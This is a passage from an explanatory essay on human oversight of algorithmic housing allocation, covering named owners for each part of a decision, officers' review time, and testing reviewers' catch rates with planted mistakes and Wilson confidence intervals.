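The housing officer could be allowed to pause one vacancy for two days while someone checks an exclusion. If officers found the same fault twice in a month, the director would have to suspend the filter or explain in writing why she hadn't. Pauses leave flats empty, so the office would need a slower manual procedure to fall back on. Managers would also have to accept some mistaken pauses, because an officer who gets into trouble for one won't pause a vacancy again.

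### An owner for the list

When an organisation uses a ranking built from participants' models, one of its managers should still have to explain the result, because the organisation chose to use that ranking. If a food pantry never appears among the top twelve, 23 people's models have contributed to that, and none of those people could explain it. Lee and colleagues observe that the organisation has less control over the algorithm when participants' models directly determine its ranking, but it still decides whether to use the algorithm.

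Barot concludes that the organisation that uses a system and the company that designs it must share responsibility. Sharing can easily become diffusion, though, unless each part of the work has one owner who can explain and change it:

| Part of the decision | Owner | What the owner must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Which needs count, and how much | Head of housing policy | Why illness outweighs waiting time |
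| Whether the software applies the rule correctly | Supplier's technical lead | What tests the software passed |
| Length of the list and treatment of missing data | Manager | How results change with ten files instead of four |
| Accuracy of the records | Head of applications | How often clerks make errors |
| Use of the filter, and every exclusion | Director | Why a particular household was not on the list |
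| The pick | Officer | Why B and not the other three |

The director's entry deliberately overlaps with the others. The family of five shouldn't have to work out whether a clerk, a programmer or a manager caused their exclusion before complaining. British courts faced a similar problem with workers who had inhaled asbestos at several employers and couldn't prove which exposure had made them ill. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from a 2006 ruling that made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Later that year, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the liable employers. A single place to claim is a great advantage for people with little money or time.

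Naming owners may encourage them to hide mistakes. The EDPS warns that blaming an individual after a failure hinders learning, and recommends examining training, procedures and interface design as well. An office can reduce this risk by separating the duty to explain from discipline, and by punishing concealment more severely than error.

### Five minutes a case

Suppose a regional housing service makes 300 allocations a week, as many as the smaller office makes in a year. A proper review takes 12 minutes: two for each of four files, two to check the exclusions and two to write reasons. Reviewing a week's allocations would take 300 × 12 = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours.

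If the service assigns one officer with 25 hours a week, she has five minutes for each case. Checking the exclusions and writing her reasons leaves one minute for the files, or 15 seconds each. The service would need 2.4 officers with her hours for the review it designed. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue had a similar limit, with less than five minutes for each of 100 donations in an eight-hour day.

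The service could keep one officer and give some cases less attention. If she spent 12 minutes on each of 90 cases and two minutes on each of the other 210, she would use exactly 25 hours. But something has to select the 90, and that selection is another filter that a named person must answer for. The service should not tell people in the other 210 cases that an officer has carefully reviewed the decision.

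Barot reports that people with very little time tend to follow the algorithm, apparently to save mental effort. The EDPS advises organisations to provide enough time, stable working conditions and training that includes examples of the system failing. For critical decisions, it also suggests a second reviewer, who either checks the first reviewer's decision or judges the case without knowing that decision. If the second reviewer repeats the whole review, the service needs 120 hours of review a week instead of 60.

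More time won't help if the organisation rewards the wrong thing. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system than an unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An officer judged only on the number of flats filled may spend all 12 minutes looking for the tenant who will move in fastest.

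### Sixty planted mistakes

Airport security tests X-ray screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into the images they examine at unpredictable moments and then shows them whether they noticed. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, partly because they become less alert when real errors are rare.

A housing service could plant 60 fictional applicants whom the filter has wrongly excluded, one for each of 60 vacancies. The original officer, who sees four files and cannot open the rest, would catch none of them, however careful she was. The exercise therefore tests the office's design first, and tests the officer only once she can see evidence of the mistake.

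Suppose an officer with better tools catches 45 of the 60, or 75%. A different set of 60 might have given a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, uses the observed share $\hat{p}$, the number of tests $n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

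With $\hat{p} = 0.75$ and $n = 60$, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. With 225 caught out of 300, it would narrow to between 70% and 80%.

A 75% catch rate makes her a safeguard only if few enough mistakes remain. If the filter wrongly excludes someone with the strongest claim in 1% of the regional service's 15,600 allocations a year, that is 156 cases a year. She would miss 39 of them at a 75% catch rate, but 58 at the bottom of the interval and 25 at the top. A service that had decided to tolerate up to 40 misses a year could not yet claim to have met its standard, because the test doesn't rule out a much lower catch rate.

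As with override rates, the service needs to know how often she rejects sound lists. Suppose she objects to 10% of them. In a week with three wrong lists and 297 sound ones, she would catch about two mistakes and raise about 30 false alarms. If each objection takes 12 minutes to investigate, the week's objections would add more than six hours of work.

A reviewer's good overall score can hide a serious weakness. She might catch all 40 planted errors in household size but only five of 20 exclusions caused by irregular income. She would score 45 out of 60 while giving people with irregular incomes little protection.

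No single percentage is therefore enough to call a check a "safeguard". It would be reasonable to set the tolerable number of missed mistakes before the test, judge the result by the bottom of the interval, and do this separately for each important kind of error. At 75%, the officer is a useful check if applicants also get receipts and can challenge errors before the office lets the flat. If a missed mistake could deprive a patient of a donor organ, and nobody else would catch it, a system that needs her to be right every time isn't safe enough to use.

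A second reviewer with the same catch rate would leave about 6% of the mistakes undetected (25% × 25%), but only if the two reviewers' misses were independent. Two officers looking at the same misleading screen will probably overlook many of the same applicants.

Testing people this way is hard. The testers need mistakes that everyone agrees are mistakes, so they can plant a wrong household size but not a disputed judgement about whether illness should outweigh waiting time. Officers may learn to recognise fictional families. If all 60 appear in one week, the officer may also be more alert than usual, and the result will overstate how well she does in an ordinary month.

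Results may not transfer between people either. Chiodo and colleagues, citing Langer and co-authors (2025) among others, say that successful oversight depends on a person's technical skills, knowledge of the field and attitude to technology, as well as on the set-up. An officer's 75% is therefore weak evidence of how well the colleague who covers her holidays would do, or how well she would do herself after the supplier redesigns the screen. The service would have to repeat the test after each major change, and someone other than the manager who set her workload should run it.
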